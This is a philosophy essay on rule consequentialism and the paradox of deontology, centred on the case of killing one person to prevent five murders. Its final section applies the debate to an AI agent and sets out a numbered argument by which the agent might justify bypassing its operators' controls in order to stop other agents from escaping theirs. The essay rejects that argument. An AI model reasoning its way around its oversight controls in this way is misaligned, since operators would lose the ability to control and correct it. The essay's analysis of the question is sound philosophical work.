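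If Hooker is right, an agent can refuse to kill the sixth person without defeating her deepest aim. She wants fewer murders, but she cares more about acting in a way she can defend to everyone. The original argument for the killing depends on the assumption that only the number of objectionable acts matters, which she can deny.

The reply does show that the theory is not contradictory. But the wish to act defensibly is not by itself a reason to refuse. Act consequentialism is impartial too, and killing one person to save five gives nobody special standing. The case for refusing therefore depends on the agent's further belief that rule consequentialism is the right impartial theory, and so on whether she has good reason to follow its rules even when doing so produces less good.

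### Are there better reasons to obey or to disobey?

Rajczi thinks Hooker has defeated the usual version of the incoherence objection, and so offers a different one about moral reasons. Suppose one act would do the most good and the ideal code requires another. Rule consequentialists rank codes by how much good they would produce, which suggests that more good is better. It is natural to add that we have more moral reason to do what produces more good. If so, we have more moral reason to break the code than to follow it, even if we ignore self-interest. In the five-murders case, we would have more moral reason to kill the sixth person than to spare them, since four more people would live.

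One could also try to answer this by reflective equilibrium, building a theory of reasons to fit particular convictions, such as the one most of us confidently hold that we have decisive moral reason not to kill innocent people. Rajczi replies that reflective equilibrium has to take account of general principles too. A rule consequentialist seems committed to one such principle, that there is reason to produce more of the good. Hooker could keep the theory without the old argument for it, which began with a commitment to maximise the good, but the idea that more good is better is harder to give up because the theory uses it to rank codes.

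Rajczi considers several responses to this problem. Derek Parfit argued that the rules with the best effects are also the only ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. If so, respect for persons might give us a reason to follow them. But respect would then be the reason the rules matter, and the theory would be consequentialist only in what it tells people to do. Another response appeals to the equal value of persons. That value plausibly gives us reason not to harm people, but it is much less clear why it gives us reason to follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone accepted and followed them. Even if those rules include one against harm, that could be a coincidence.

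The remaining option is to say that when the ideal code forbids an act, that is itself a decisive moral reason not to do it. Woodard suggests that a rule consequentialist could trace every reason to a rule in the code, which would be a version of this view. The view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why an agent should follow rules that would do great good if everyone followed them, when many people don't. And if the rules are those that best promote well-being, it doesn't explain why they should be chosen for well-being rather than, say, equality.

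Rule consequentialism's explanation seems to end too soon, even though, as Rajczi says, every explanation ends somewhere. Rajczi regards this as a weakness to be weighed against those of rival theories, not as a refutation. That seems fair for the theory as a whole. But the weakness is more serious when the theory is used to answer the paradox of deontology, because the defender of a constraint has to give the families of the five victims a reason, and "the best code forbade it" sounds like only part of one.

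### Morality as a social practice

Susan Wolf and David Copp offer a further reply to the charge of incoherence. On Wolf's view, as Hooker reports it, morality is a loose and informal institution made up of rules that define things like roles, moves and penalties. We can say that its point is to bring about the greatest good without being committed to making that the point of our own lives. Following the rules when they don't maximise the good is therefore neither inconsistent nor rule worship.

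According to Copp, the purpose of morality is to give people dispositions that let them live together with as little conflict as possible, meet their needs, pursue what they value and cooperate on shared projects. An ideal code is one that would serve this purpose at least as well as any other if it were current in a society.

Football is a practice of this kind. The offside rule exists to make the game better to play and watch, but a defender has no duty to let in a goal because a draw would be more exciting. The comparison is less helpful when lives are at stake, because any decent agent in the five-murders case cares whether five people die, while a defender need not care whether the match is exciting. Wolf shows that an agent can coherently follow the rules without sharing the purpose of the practice. An agent who does share it still needs to know why her part in the practice matters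 more than the five lives.

Chappell discusses a similar defence with a reader called Brandon in the comments on *Objections to Rule Consequentialism*. Brandon holds that words like "right" and "wrong" concern how people coordinate for the common good. He argues that a shared stand against murder makes for a better society, which outweighs whatever someone might gain by breaking the rule in a freak case. Chappell replies that if breaking the rule put the shared stand at risk, act consequentialists would oppose it too. They disagree with rule consequentialists only about acts that carry no such risk, such as the killing in the five-murders case, which nobody will find out about.

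Chappell also suspects that this defence changes the subject. If "wrong" only means "forbidden by the best public code", a rule consequentialist can call the killing wrong without denying that the agent ought, all things considered, to do it. Chappell finds it "completely obvious" that people sometimes ought to do what the best public code forbids. This is not obvious in the five-murders case, and anyone who believes in the constraint will deny that the agent ought to kill. The distinction still matters, because Wolf and Copp's account supports the constraint only if an act's being wrong by the rules of the practice settles whether the agent should do it.

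Hooker agrees with Wolf and Copp about the nature of morality but doesn't think their view can support rule consequentialism on its own. Someone first has to show that the view fits our beliefs about morality better than rival views do. The defence from social practice therefore also depends on reflective equilibrium.

### Giving the agent a value of her own

A recent theory called hybrid consequentialism tries to supply the missing reason by ranking outcomes in two ways. One ranking is agent-neutral and belongs to an impartial observer, who has no personal ties, never acts, and uses the ranking to select the best code. The other ranking is for people who act. It includes everything the observer values, but also counts it as good, relative to an agent, that she acts on a principle from the best code and shows a virtue in doing so. A character trait counts as a virtue only if it would benefit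 everyone in a society of virtuous people and is desirable in the world as it is. An act is right if no alternative has more value relative to the agent.

The two rankings do not conflict, because they give reasons to different people. The theory also handles some cases in which it would be foolish to follow the best code. In an example of Hooker's, ten people have fallen into the sea, and ten people on deck could throw them lifejackets. If each threw one, that would be enough, so the best code might require no more. But you see that the other nine are doing nothing. According to hybrid consequentialism, you should keep throwing lifejackets, because the value of having done exactly your share is small compared with nine lives. Podgorski's jumping jacks are not a problem either, because a disposition to do them when they only cause harm is not desirable in the actual world and so isn't a virtue.

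To apply the theory to the five murders, let *v* be the agent-relative value, measured in lives, of acting justly by refusing to kill. Killing the sixth person has a value of −1, and refusing has a value of −5 + *v*, so the agent should refuse only if *v* is greater than 4. If the killing would prevent a hundred murders, *v* would have to be greater than 99. The theory can therefore produce a constraint with a threshold, but only once *v* has a value. If *v* is very small, the theory requires what act consequentialism requires, and if it is very large, people should almost always follow the best code. A defender can say that reflective equilibrium will determine the value of *v*, just as it has to determine how much priority Hooker gives to the worst off.

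Rule consequentialism was supposed to improve on Portmore's theory by explaining the constraint without agent-relative value. Hybrid consequentialism keeps only a little of this advantage. The observer selects the best code by a neutral ranking, and that code determines which acts have extra value for the agent, so the theory doesn't need a separate postulate for each kind of wrong. But it must still postulate that such acts have extra value, and how much. A comparison of codes no longer settles how strict the ban is, and Hooker's argument from parsimony counts against the theory much as it counts against Portmore's.

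The theory also no longer holds that an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it, so it is not rule consequentialism in the sense used here. The agent would also find it harder to explain her refusal to the five families, because she would have to tell them that, relative to her, acting justly was worth more than four lives. She would face the charge of self-absorption that Bruns brings against defenders of constraints, a charge that rule consequentialism had seemed well placed to avoid. These are serious drawbacks to accept for the sake of a reason to refuse, especially if the original theory was already consistent.

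### Where the argument for the theory begins

The strength of the incoherence objection depends on why someone accepts rule consequentialism. An older argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces through John Austin, Richard Brandt and John Harsanyi, starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences and adds that judging acts by rules has better consequences than judging each act by its own results. The five murders are a problem for people who accept the theory for this reason. They wanted rules because people make mistakes, favour themselves and frighten one another, but this agent makes no mistake and will frighten nobody. They can still advise people to live by the ban, but act consequentialists give the same advice. The encyclopedia entry concedes that Hooker's defence looks weaker for people who rely on the older argument, because their starting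 point is so close to an overriding commitment to maximise the good.

People who reach the theory by reflective equilibrium are in a better position. They begin with many convictions, perhaps including that it would be wrong to kill the sixth person, and accept rule consequentialism because it connects and explains them. They never assumed that the right act must have the best results, so they don't contradict themselves when they refuse a better result. But they must accept the drawback that Rajczi identifies and trust the method. Chappell does not trust it, and thinks we should judge a theory much more by our deeper understanding of what matters than by our intuitions about cases. Dale Miller, whom Rajczi quotes, also wonders whether Hooker overestimates how many of our convictions would survive reflection. If enough of them do, it is coherent to choose rules for their results and then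 refuse the better result. But if the agent accepted the rules only because they lead to better results, it is hard to see what could persuade the agent to keep to them in this case.

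## Does the theory give the right reason why the killing is wrong?

Even if the ideal code forbids killing the sixth person and an agent can coherently follow it, rule consequentialism might reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Someone who objects to torturing cats only because the noise disturbs the neighbours is right that it is wrong, but has missed what is wrong with it. According to rule consequentialism, the killing is wrong because lives go better when people generally accept a ban on killing. Critics think the reason should have more to do with the person killed. Hooker mentions this kind of complaint in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, where he describes the charge that the theory gives an implausible account of ultimate moral reasons even if its verdicts are acceptable. He lists it among newer objections that he does not try to answer there.

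The theory's reason seems reasonable for an ordinary murder. The theory counts victims' loss of life when scoring moral codes, so its case for banning murder rests largely on what murder does to people like the victim.

That connection is missing in a minimising case. In the invented figures used earlier, killing the sixth person would be one of the 100 correct uses of the permission to kill. Those uses save a net 400 lives, so they count in favour of the permission. The case against it is the 500 wrongful killings and the harm done by fear, and only his small share of the fear concerns the sixth person. The ban protects him because other people would misuse the permission elsewhere.

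### Constraints that depend on conditions

In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling (1998) compare constraints with things that are good in themselves. If pleasure is good in itself, it is good in every possible world. People can affect how much pleasure there is, but not whether it is good. They say deontologists think of constraints in the same way, so that nobody can create a constraint by accepting it or escape one by rejecting it.

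The bans in the ideal code are different, because accepting them is good only as a means, and only in some possible worlds. McNaughton and Rawling therefore call them "ersatz constraints". They add that a rule consequentialist can admit that people in the best possible world would not treat these rules as universally binding. On this view, the ban on killing is second best, and we should accept it because we have so little chance of reaching that world.

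The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection more simply. Rule consequentialism makes the justification of familiar rules depend on facts such as what human nature is like, but some of these rules seem necessarily justified.

A rule consequentialist can fairly reply that her fundamental principle, that the best code determines which acts are wrong, is true in every possible world, and that only its implications vary, as they do on any theory. If people came back to life an hour after being killed, killing one person to prevent five killings would be more like knocking someone unconscious, and most deontologists would presumably judge it less severely. McNaughton and Rawling also say that they are not arguing for deontology. They suppose that the prohibition on treating people in certain ways is basic, and point out that every moral theory has basic principles. The rule consequentialist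 can agree with this last point but deny that the ban on killing is basic.

So besides pointing out that the ban depends on facts, the critic needs a case in which different facts would change the theory's verdict but should not change ours.

### If the exception became safe and free

If a harmless injection at birth could instil any moral code and enable people to recognise minimising cases infallibly, teaching the exception for killings that prevent more killings would take no effort or resources, nobody would kill by mistake, and bluffs would fail. In the earlier formula, *q* would be 1, so each killing that prevented five others would gain 4 − *c* lives. The main harms left in *c* would be the genuine threats that the exception invites and any unease people still felt. Unless these harms amounted to at least four lives per use of the exception, the best code for the injected people would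 permit killing the sixth person.

Suppose the sixth person asks why the agent may kill him, when nobody was allowed to kill his grandfather in the same position. The rule consequentialist would have to answer that children can now learn the exception without difficulty and no longer grow up to misapply it. That seems to have nothing to do with him. In the five-murders case, the agent is by stipulation certain of the facts and no panic will follow, yet people who believe in the constraint still think that she must not kill. If her reliability does not weaken the sixth person's claim not to be killed, it is hard to see why other people's reliability should.

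A defender could accept the new verdict. Anyone in the injected society who might be one of the six, but doesn't know which, would be safer under the permission. People there might see the permission as some societies see conscription, as a dreadful burden for those it falls on but a fair risk for everyone to share. Our convictions come from a world without infallible neighbours, so we should be less confident in them when we judge the injected society. But Hooker defends his theory on the grounds that it fits our convictions, and many people's conviction about the sixth person will not change when they hear about the injection.

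Hooker's current formula partly excludes such cases. In 2005, replying to Arneson and another critic, Alison McIntyre, he accepted that his earlier formula needed revising. The new version, which Woollard quotes, leaves out generations born after some innovation has made complex or demanding codes much easier to internalise. Hooker and Fletcher explain that this excludes future people whose natures differ from ours because of genetic engineering or some other breakthrough.

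The theory needs some such restriction. If most of the people who will ever live are going to have the injection, the code with the best results over all new generations might include the exception. The theory would then permit an agent today who has not had the injection to kill because of the abilities of people not yet born.

However, the restriction covers only developments that make codes easier to internalise. A machine that detected planned murders infallibly could make the exception much safer without making it easier to teach, and so might still change the ideal code. It is also unclear what the injected people may do. They may kill the sixth person if the best code for people like them applies. If the best code for people like us applies instead, they may not kill him, but only because of problems that their own society no longer has.

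Suikkanen argues in *A Dilemma for Rule-Consequentialism* that both ways of responding to changed circumstances have unacceptable results. Suppose first that the old code still determines what is wrong. A demon begins to interfere whenever someone keeps a promise, leaving the person who was promised something slightly worse off than if the promise had been broken. The harm is too small to trigger the prevent-disaster rule, so people must keep their promises anyway.

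Now suppose that the code changes with the circumstances, and that an angel begins to compensate the victims of sadists, leaving them slightly better off overall. The best code would then publicly permit people to hurt others against their will for pleasure. Suikkanen thinks most of us would still call the sadists' acts wrong, because sadists treat their victims as mere tools and ignore their objections.

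The injection raises the same problem without relying on a repulsive motive, since the agent wants only to save five people. But because five lives are at stake, some people will be less sure that the killing would remain wrong.

### Facts about the wrong people

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, citing Arneson's *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, describes a "sibling" of the contingency objection, which is that rule consequentialism makes the justification of rules depend on the wrong facts. This objection is stronger than McNaughton and Rawling's because it does not assume that any moral rule holds in every possible world. On this objection, the ban on killing may depend on facts, provided they are relevant. The fact that people who are killed stay dead is clearly relevant, but the effort of teaching children an exception does not seem to be.

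In *Rule-Consequentialism and Irrelevant Others*, Portmore (2009) argues that, on Hooker's theory, how much people on Earth must sacrifice for the less fortunate depends on whether other people live on some distant planet, even if nobody on Earth could ever affect those people.

A similar example can be given about killing. In the invented figures, the permission to kill does harm equivalent to 300 deaths on Earth. Suppose a distant planet has the same number of minimising cases, but its people have always judged them perfectly and have never feared one another. The permission would save 400 lives there, so across both planets it would do better than the ban by the equivalent of 100 lives. Hooker's formula scores codes by their internalisation "everywhere", so the ideal code would permit the agent on Earth to kill the sixth person. The 2005 restriction would not help, because no new development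 made the other planet's people reliable.

Hooker could limit the permission to people who judge such cases well, but people who judge badly often don't realise it. He could also choose a separate code for each planet. But he assumes that at least the basic moral rules are the same for everyone, and he would have to explain why planets should have separate codes if countries or families should not.

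A rule consequentialist might reply that a shared code ought to depend on facts about other people, which is plausible for some rules. Which side of the road I should drive on depends on what other drivers do, and a good system of property depends on how people respond to it. But the reason not to kill someone seems less dependent on other people. If two strangers were stranded for good on an island, each would have the same reason not to kill the other as anyone in a city has. Rule consequentialism also forbids killing on the island, but its explanation relies on the effects of a code on billions of people elsewhere.

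### A status that forbids the killing

One victim-centred explanation is that people are inviolable, meaning that nobody may violate them, even to reduce the total number of violations. McNaughton and Rawling examine Thomas Nagel's 1995 version, which draws on Frances Kamm and Warren Quinn. Nagel argued that it is bad for people to be harmed in certain ways, and that it is "an additional and independent evil" if harming them in those ways is permissible. The five remain inviolable even when the murderers violate them, because the murderers cannot make it permissible to do so.

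Bruns develops Kamm's idea into what he calls the hyperinviolability account. On this account, constraints express the elevated worth of persons, and people's standing takes moral priority over what happens to them. Bruns presents this as an agent-neutral theory. It does not rely on the idea that each agent should be especially concerned with her own acts.

This gives the agent a better answer to the sixth person. She can say that she refuses to kill him because of his status, which does not depend on how hard the exception is to teach, how often his neighbours make mistakes or who lives on other planets. So the injection would not make killing him permissible.

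This account is most vulnerable to the paradox when we consider what the agent can say to the families of the five. She can tell them that nobody was permitted to kill their relatives for any purpose, but their relatives will still die. Bruns accepts that inviolability accounts face their own version of the value puzzle.

People's high status might instead consist in having a strong claim to be saved. Bruns calls this "saveability" and considers it among other measures of a person's moral importance. If the agent were required to kill the sixth person, each of the six would have a stronger claim to be saved when in the position of the five. It is not obvious that a morality shows people more respect by forbidding others to kill them than by requiring others to do more to save them.

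McNaughton and Rawling believe in constraints, but they don't think the value of inviolability can explain them. They consider whether Nagel's argument could mean that people gain a sense of their own worth by living in a society that accepts rights. Nagel rejects this reading because it places the value in the sense of worth rather than in inviolability itself. The reading would also revive the paradox, since someone who valued the acceptance of rights might promote it more effectively by not accepting them herself.

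The argument might instead mean that inviolability is valuable in itself, so we should adopt a morality that includes it. But adopting a morality cannot change whether people are inviolable. Nagel also admits that more people may be violated under a morality with constraints, because it restricts what good people may do to stop wrongdoers. The value of inviolability might then not outweigh the additional violations.

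Nagel claims that people already have rights, and that we can support this by seeing that we would all be worse off without them. He concedes that this is "a curious type of argument", since we cannot usually show that something is true by showing that it would be better if it were. He thinks such reasoning may still have a place in ethics, but McNaughton and Rawling see no reason to make this exception. They also press an objection that Nagel himself raises, that the argument is circular because the value missing from a morality without rights seems to be simply the existence of rights. Nagel replies that any attempt to clarify a fundamental moral idea will involve looking at the same thing in a different way.

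This is a strong criticism of arguing that people are inviolable because it is valuable to be inviolable. It is weaker against someone who simply believes that people are inviolable and uses the idea to describe what is wrong with the killing. But that position is close to McNaughton and Rawling's own. They suggest that the constraint might rest on the relationship an agent would have with someone she tortured, or on a common humanity that already relates everyone, but they do not think it can be derived from anything more basic. A rule consequentialist at least tries to derive it. She can also explain why the constraint should give way when a million lives are at stake, whereas a defender of inviolability must either make the constraint absolute or explain why inviolability permits the killing in that case.

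Rule consequentialists could also adopt the reading that Nagel rejects. If people gain a sense of their own worth from knowing that nobody may kill them to reduce the number of killings, that is a benefit of accepting the ban. They might lose this benefit in the injected society even though nobody there misuses the exception. If the loss outweighed four lives per use of the exception, the best code would still contain the strict ban. The theory's reason would then be closer to the one its critics want, because it would concern how other people may treat the sixth person. But it would still depend on how people feel about that treatment. If another injection stopped them from minding, the ban would again lose its justification.

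### The reason a good person acts on

A rule consequentialist can also say that her critics have confused the ground for a rule with the reason a good person acts on. As Woodard explains, the ideal code accounts for *why* there is a reason not to do something, but people who have internalised the code are simply averse to doing it. When someone with the ideal code faces the sixth person, she refuses because it would be killing him, without thinking about the expected value of rules. She may have internalised the ban on killing without ever hearing of the theory that justifies it.

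This difference is not odd. A parent who gets up in the night to feed a crying baby does so for the baby's sake, even though the best argument for giving parents special responsibility for their own children may be that children in general do better that way.

On Woodard's account, the fact that an act would break such a rule really does count against the act, so rule consequentialists don't have to treat the agent's reason as a useful illusion. They can correctly say that what is wrong with this act is that it would kill him, and then explain why killing is wrong by saying that a code with this ban has the best results.

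This is a good reply to the charge that rule consequentialism would give decent people the wrong thoughts. It does not answer the objections about contingency and the wrong facts, because they concern the ground for the rule. Suppose an agent is raised with the strict ban, and the ideal code later changes because the injection is introduced. She will probably still refuse to kill the sixth person, for the same reason. The theory would imply that this reason no longer makes the killing wrong, although nothing about the sixth person or what she would be doing to him has changed. If the killing is wrong because he is inviolable, her reason is still a good one.

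The reply is also less straightforward for people who accept rule consequentialism themselves. Hooker's example is Sue, whose fundamental moral motive is to do what is impartially defensible. She may also be averse to killing and notice only that aversion when she refuses. But if she became convinced that the ideal code contained the exception, her fundamental motive would no longer support refusing. Someone with the same aversion who had never heard of the theory would have no such reason to reconsider.

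## If the killing is wrong, should anyone hope that it happens?

Sue's aversion to killing may explain why she refuses to kill the sixth person herself. But if someone else has the choice and she can only watch, her aversion does not settle whether she should hope that the agent kills one person so that five others live, or that the agent refuses.

The five-murders case comes from Kieran Setiya, who believes in constraints and would tell her to hope for the refusal. According to Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints*, Setiya argued in 2018 that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, then in general you should not want anyone else to do so either. On this view, everyone should prefer the five killings to the one killing that would prevent them. This preference is agent-neutral, like the rule consequentialist's, but it ranks the two outcomes in the opposite order.

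Setiya concludes that even a consequentialist need not kill the sixth person, if consequentialism only tells people to bring about the consequences they should prefer, and those preferences are the same for everyone. Chappell finds Setiya convincing about what common-sense morality tells bystanders to want (*Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, 2017), but rejects this definition of consequentialism as both too strong and too weak (*Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction*, 2017).

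Setiya noticed that his view has an odd implication. Two murders are better than five, so if five murders are better than one killing that prevents them, two murders are also better than that killing. On his view, then, we should prefer a world in which two people commit ordinary murders to a world in which one well-meaning person kills once and saves five lives.

He accepts this. He thinks that if only a wrongful killing can save five people, their situation is already as bad as if they were going to die, and "the damage has been done". The agent's killing then adds another victim. Chappell objects that, if this were true, saving the five would achieve little, which is hard to believe, since all five would survive.

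### What a failed attempt adds

Chappell turns this objection into a new paradox by comparing three outcomes.

- *Five killings.* The agent refuses, and the five murderers kill their victims.
- *One killing that prevents five.* The agent kills the sixth person, and the five survive.
- *Six killings.* The agent kills the sixth person to save the five, but the attempt fails and they die too.

If the agent kills one person to prevent five murders and fails, the outcome is far worse than if the killing had succeeded, because five more people are murdered. Even someone who begged the agent not to kill must hope, once the one person is dead, that the killing prevents the other murders.

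The same six people die in the failed attempt as in six ordinary murders, in which the agent kills the sixth person for fun. The agent's wish to save five people surely doesn't make matters worse, so the failed attempt is no worse than the six murders, and six murders are only one murder worse than five.

A believer in constraints who shares Setiya's preference ranks the successful attempt below the five killings. But the failed attempt is at most one murder worse than the five killings, so it must be less than one murder worse than the successful attempt. Since the failed attempt involves five more murders than the successful one, this believer has to say that those five murders together matter less than one murder normally does. Chappell thinks this undermines the constraint, because people accepted it on the ground that killing is extremely serious.

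A simple sum makes the difficulty easier to see, though Chappell does not assume that the badness of killings adds up. Let an ordinary murder count as 1 unit of badness and a killing meant to prevent other killings count as *x*.

| Outcome | Badness | If *x* = 1 | If *x* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five killings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One killing that prevents five | *x* | 1 | 6 |
| Six killings, after a failed attempt | 5 + *x* | 6 | 11 |
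| Six ordinary murders | 6 | 6 | 6 |

To rank the five killings as better than the one, *x* must be greater than 5. The failed attempt then counts as more than 10, so the agent would have done much better to kill the sixth person for fun. Someone might argue that using a person as a means is worse than murdering him for no reason, but it would have to be more than five times worse, and I doubt that anyone believes this about the sixth person, who dies either way.

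Chappell's conclusion narrowed over time. The abstract for *Preference and Prevention*, a 2022 Nanyang Technological University talk, argues against constraints as such. The journal Free & Equal's June 2025 announcement of the published paper gives a more limited thesis, that people who accept constraints for themselves and care enough about others cannot always want others to respect those constraints. A believer in constraints can then still say that the agent must not kill, but that the rest of us may hope she does.

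### Wanting someone else to do wrong

Chappell calls this position "quiet" deontology, in contrast to the "robust" kind, on which we should want everyone to respect constraints. According to Chappell's *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, nearly every deontologist who commented on the paper, including every critical referee, ended up endorsing the quiet view. One journal rejected the paper because it considered the robust view a straw man. If these referees are typical, the paradox refutes a position that few deontologists hold.

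The quiet view is also awkward, as Chappell illustrates in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). A bystander, Ard, is so eager for the five to live that he shouts "Push!" at an agent on the footbridge. When the agent invites him to do it himself, Ard answers that this would be wrong. He admits that it would be equally wrong for the agent, but says that the agent's wrongdoing is no concern of his. Another bystander, Anders, wants nobody to push anyone and tackles the agent to the ground. Chappell considers both misguided but finds Anders more principled, because Ard seems to care only about not violating constraints himself.

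Anders could appeal to a rule that Tom Dougherty proposed in *Agent-Neutral Deontology* (2013), under which each of us should ensure that *no one* kills to prevent more killings by others. Unlike the usual ban, this rule gives everyone the same aim.

Portmore does not share these intuitions. In an earlier draft of his paper, he calls the neutral proposal implausible, partly because each of us ought to prefer, other things being equal, that someone else break a promise rather than that we break one ourselves. Even Setiya seems to accept this. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, also argue that Setiya's account misses features of constraints. Chappell is willing to add some agent-relative reasons to the neutral view, so that a person could have an extra reason not to be the one who kills.

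A reader of Chappell's essay disagrees more directly, finding it counterintuitive that we should care more about whether other people do wrong than about whether several more people die. Chappell replies that Anders need not care about wrongdoing as such, since he may simply care that nobody kills the man on the bridge as a means.

Another reader's example seems to me more damaging to Anders. Six killers are each about to murder someone for fun, and if the sixth succeeds, he will happen to stop the other five. Surely we should prefer that he succeed, even though we would much rather all six failed. Chappell agrees that this seems right and calls it a puzzle. If we may prefer that a sadist succeed because five people will live, it is odd to insist that we prefer a well-meaning agent to fail.

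Chappell directs the paradox at deontologists, and *The Cost of Constraints* does not apply it to rule consequentialism. For a rule consequentialist, a killing is equally bad whatever its purpose, so *x* is 1. The successful attempt is best, the five killings come next and the failed attempt is worst. The failed attempt is five murders worse than the successful one, as it should be, and there is no inconsistency.

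The theory avoids the paradox by rejecting Chappell's assumption that we should always prefer a permissible act to a wrong one. The drawback is that the world goes better if the agent does wrong. An impartial bystander who accepts this ranking should hope for the killing, and it seems the agent who refuses to commit it should too.

When a reader defended a similar combination of views, Chappell asked why an agent should care more about avoiding wrongness than about doing what everyone has most reason to want. This is close to Rajczi's question about reasons but harder to avoid. An agent can tell Rajczi that her deepest aim is to act defensibly. To answer Chappell, she must also explain why her conduct is defensible when everyone she would defend it to, apart perhaps from the sixth person and those close to him, rightly hopes she will do something else.

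A rule consequentialist is nevertheless better placed than Ard. Chappell argues that quiet deontologists cannot want anyone else to follow their view, and so should stop criticising consequentialist policies in public and decline seats on ethics councils. In one example, a machine will push a man off a footbridge to save five people if most of the onlookers who vote favour it. Chappell thinks the quiet deontologists among them want the machine to push, so they should abstain and let the one utilitarian decide.

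That advice does not apply to public debate about the ban on killing. A rule consequentialist wants nearly everyone to accept the ban, because its general acceptance saves lives, and public criticism of it could affect thousands of decisions. She therefore has good reason to defend the ban even while hoping that someone breaks it in one freak case. In the footbridge vote, though, she has the same problem as the quiet deontologist, because she should still be glad to lose if the ideal code forbids her to vote for the push.

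### Feelings that the code instils

One possible reply is that the ideal code shapes people's feelings as well as their acts. People who have internalised the strict ban might be unable to welcome the killing, even if they know it will save four lives on balance. A good code would have this effect because someone who hopes for a killing may go on to encourage it or help conceal it, and few of us would feel safe among neighbours who hoped someone would kill us. The code would probably produce few people like Ard.

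This may describe decent people correctly without removing the difficulty. A nurse may be unable to watch an amputation she knows the patient needs, and nobody concludes that she should prefer the patient to keep the leg. Similarly, a bystander can recoil from the killing and still judge, on calm reflection, that it would be better if it happened.

A rule consequentialist could also claim that the code determines which outcomes people *ought* to prefer. But if the code requires them to prefer the five killings, Chappell's paradox applies to them too, since they must also regard a failed attempt as far worse than a successful one. Perhaps inconsistent preferences would be the most useful to teach, but that would not make them correct, just as Chappell's demon does not make cruelty good by rewarding people who approve of it.

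The aversion is better treated as a feeling about an act. Unlike a consistent ranking of the same outcomes, feelings can change as events unfold. Before the agent acts, the bystander dreads the killing. Once the sixth person is dead, her dread can no longer prevent anything, and she can wholeheartedly hope that the five survive.

### Should a bystander stop the agent?

Now suppose the bystander is close enough to seize the agent's arm. If she does, the sixth person will live and the five will die.

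Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, asks whether we may allow other people to commit wrong acts that have the best results. His argument relies on the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. People who accept this difference should agree that pushing a hiker to her death is worse than allowing someone else to push her. They may still disagree about whether allowing it is permissible or merely less wrong.

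Mogensen thinks there is a plausible argument that hoping for the killing is permissible. To reject it, we would have to say that there is always some reason to prevent a wrong act beyond the reasons to prevent harm to its victims. He believes it would be a mistake to value preventing wrongdoing in this way.

Even if he is wrong about this, the additional reason would not help Anders much in a minimising case. It would count against the surgeon who kills one patient to save five from disease, because only the surgeon does wrong. But in the five-murders case it also counts against the five murders, so a bystander who stops the agent prevents one wrong and allows five others.

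A stronger argument for stepping in concerns the bystander's purpose. Most people would object if a doctor let a patient die, whom she could easily save, in order to use his organs for five others. One of Chappell's readers suggests a constraint against letting someone die as a means. A bystander who stands back *so that* the sixth person's death will save the five might breach it. Some philosophers take a similar middle position, on which letting such acts happen is not generally wrong, but holding back for the sake of the better result is wrong in certain cases. Chappell allows that even Ard could accept a duty to intervene on this basis, but notes that Ard would resent it and wish he had been standing further away.

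For a rule consequentialist, the ban on killing doesn't settle the question, because a bystander who does nothing has not killed anyone. The ideal code also needs a rule for bystanders, and that rule depends on how often people who kill to prevent other killings are right. In the invented figures used earlier, 100 of 600 such killers were right and 500 were wrong. If bystanders had stopped them all, they would have lost a net 400 lives in the first group and saved 500 in the second, for an overall gain of 100. If 150 of the killers had been right, stopping everyone would have lost a net 600 lives and saved 450, for an overall loss of 150.

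A simple rule of protecting people from attack would probably do better than these sums suggest. Bystanders usually have a few seconds to decide, and they see the attack but not the evidence that led to it. The rule also reassures potential victims.

In the case as described, however, the bystander knows all the facts. If the code requires her to intervene, she must use force to bring about an outcome she considers worse by four lives. That is harder to accept than a ban on killing, which requires the agent only to leave an innocent person alone. Allowing well-informed bystanders to stand back would also be less dangerous than allowing people to kill, because the exception would apply only when somebody else had already decided to break the ban. The best code might therefore include this exception. The sixth person could then demand that the agent not kill him, but could not demand that a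 well-informed bystander stop the agent.

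## What should an AI that knows the purpose of its rules do in such a case?

An AI agent can face a minimising case in which nobody's life is at stake. Suppose an agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, has a rule never to bypass the controls its operators place on it. It discovers that five other agents are about to bypass theirs. It can stop all five, but only by bypassing its own controls for a minute. Each breach would do equal harm, nobody would ever find out about the agent's own breach, and the agent is certain of all this.

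The agent also knows that its developers adopted the rule because they wanted fewer AI systems to escape human control. It might reason like this.

1. The purpose of this rule is to reduce a certain kind of harm.
2. If I break the rule now, there will be less of that harm.
3. So breaking the rule now serves its purpose better than keeping it.
4. I should keep a rule only when keeping it serves its purpose.
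5. So I should break the rule.

A rule consequentialist can accept the first three steps but rejects the fourth. The purpose helps to explain why the rule belongs in the code, and the code determines what the agent may do. If the ideal code forbids agents to get round their controls and makes no exception for minimising cases, the agent must not get round its controls even in such a case.

The fourth step is sensible for some rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind the company's public framework for how its models should behave. The framework advised earlier models to show their work before answering calculation problems, because they might not have worked out on their own that they should. Newer models learn the habit in training. A model that could reliably get the answer without showing its work would lose little by ignoring such advice,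 unless somebody wanted to check the answer. Act consequentialists think of all moral rules roughly as aids for agents who might otherwise choose badly.

Purpose also matters when a rule is unclear. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, and to use the company's stated goals to settle ambiguities. For example, it may be unclear whether a rule against getting round controls forbids an agent to use a password that an operator has revealed by mistake, and the rule's purpose suggests that it does. In the case of the five agents, however, the rule is clear, so appealing to its purpose would replace the rule instead of interpreting it.

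Whether an AI can resist the fourth step depends on why it accepts the rule. If it accepts the rule only because agents who hold it produce better results, it has no reason to keep the rule once it is certain that breaking it would produce better results. This is the incoherence objection again, and an AI can give Hooker's answer only if it cares more about acting defensibly than about producing the most good.

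Ordinary behaviour may not reveal which kind of AI a developer has made. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. One model might leave its controls alone because the code forbids interference, and another because interference usually does harm. They would behave identically until interference would do good.

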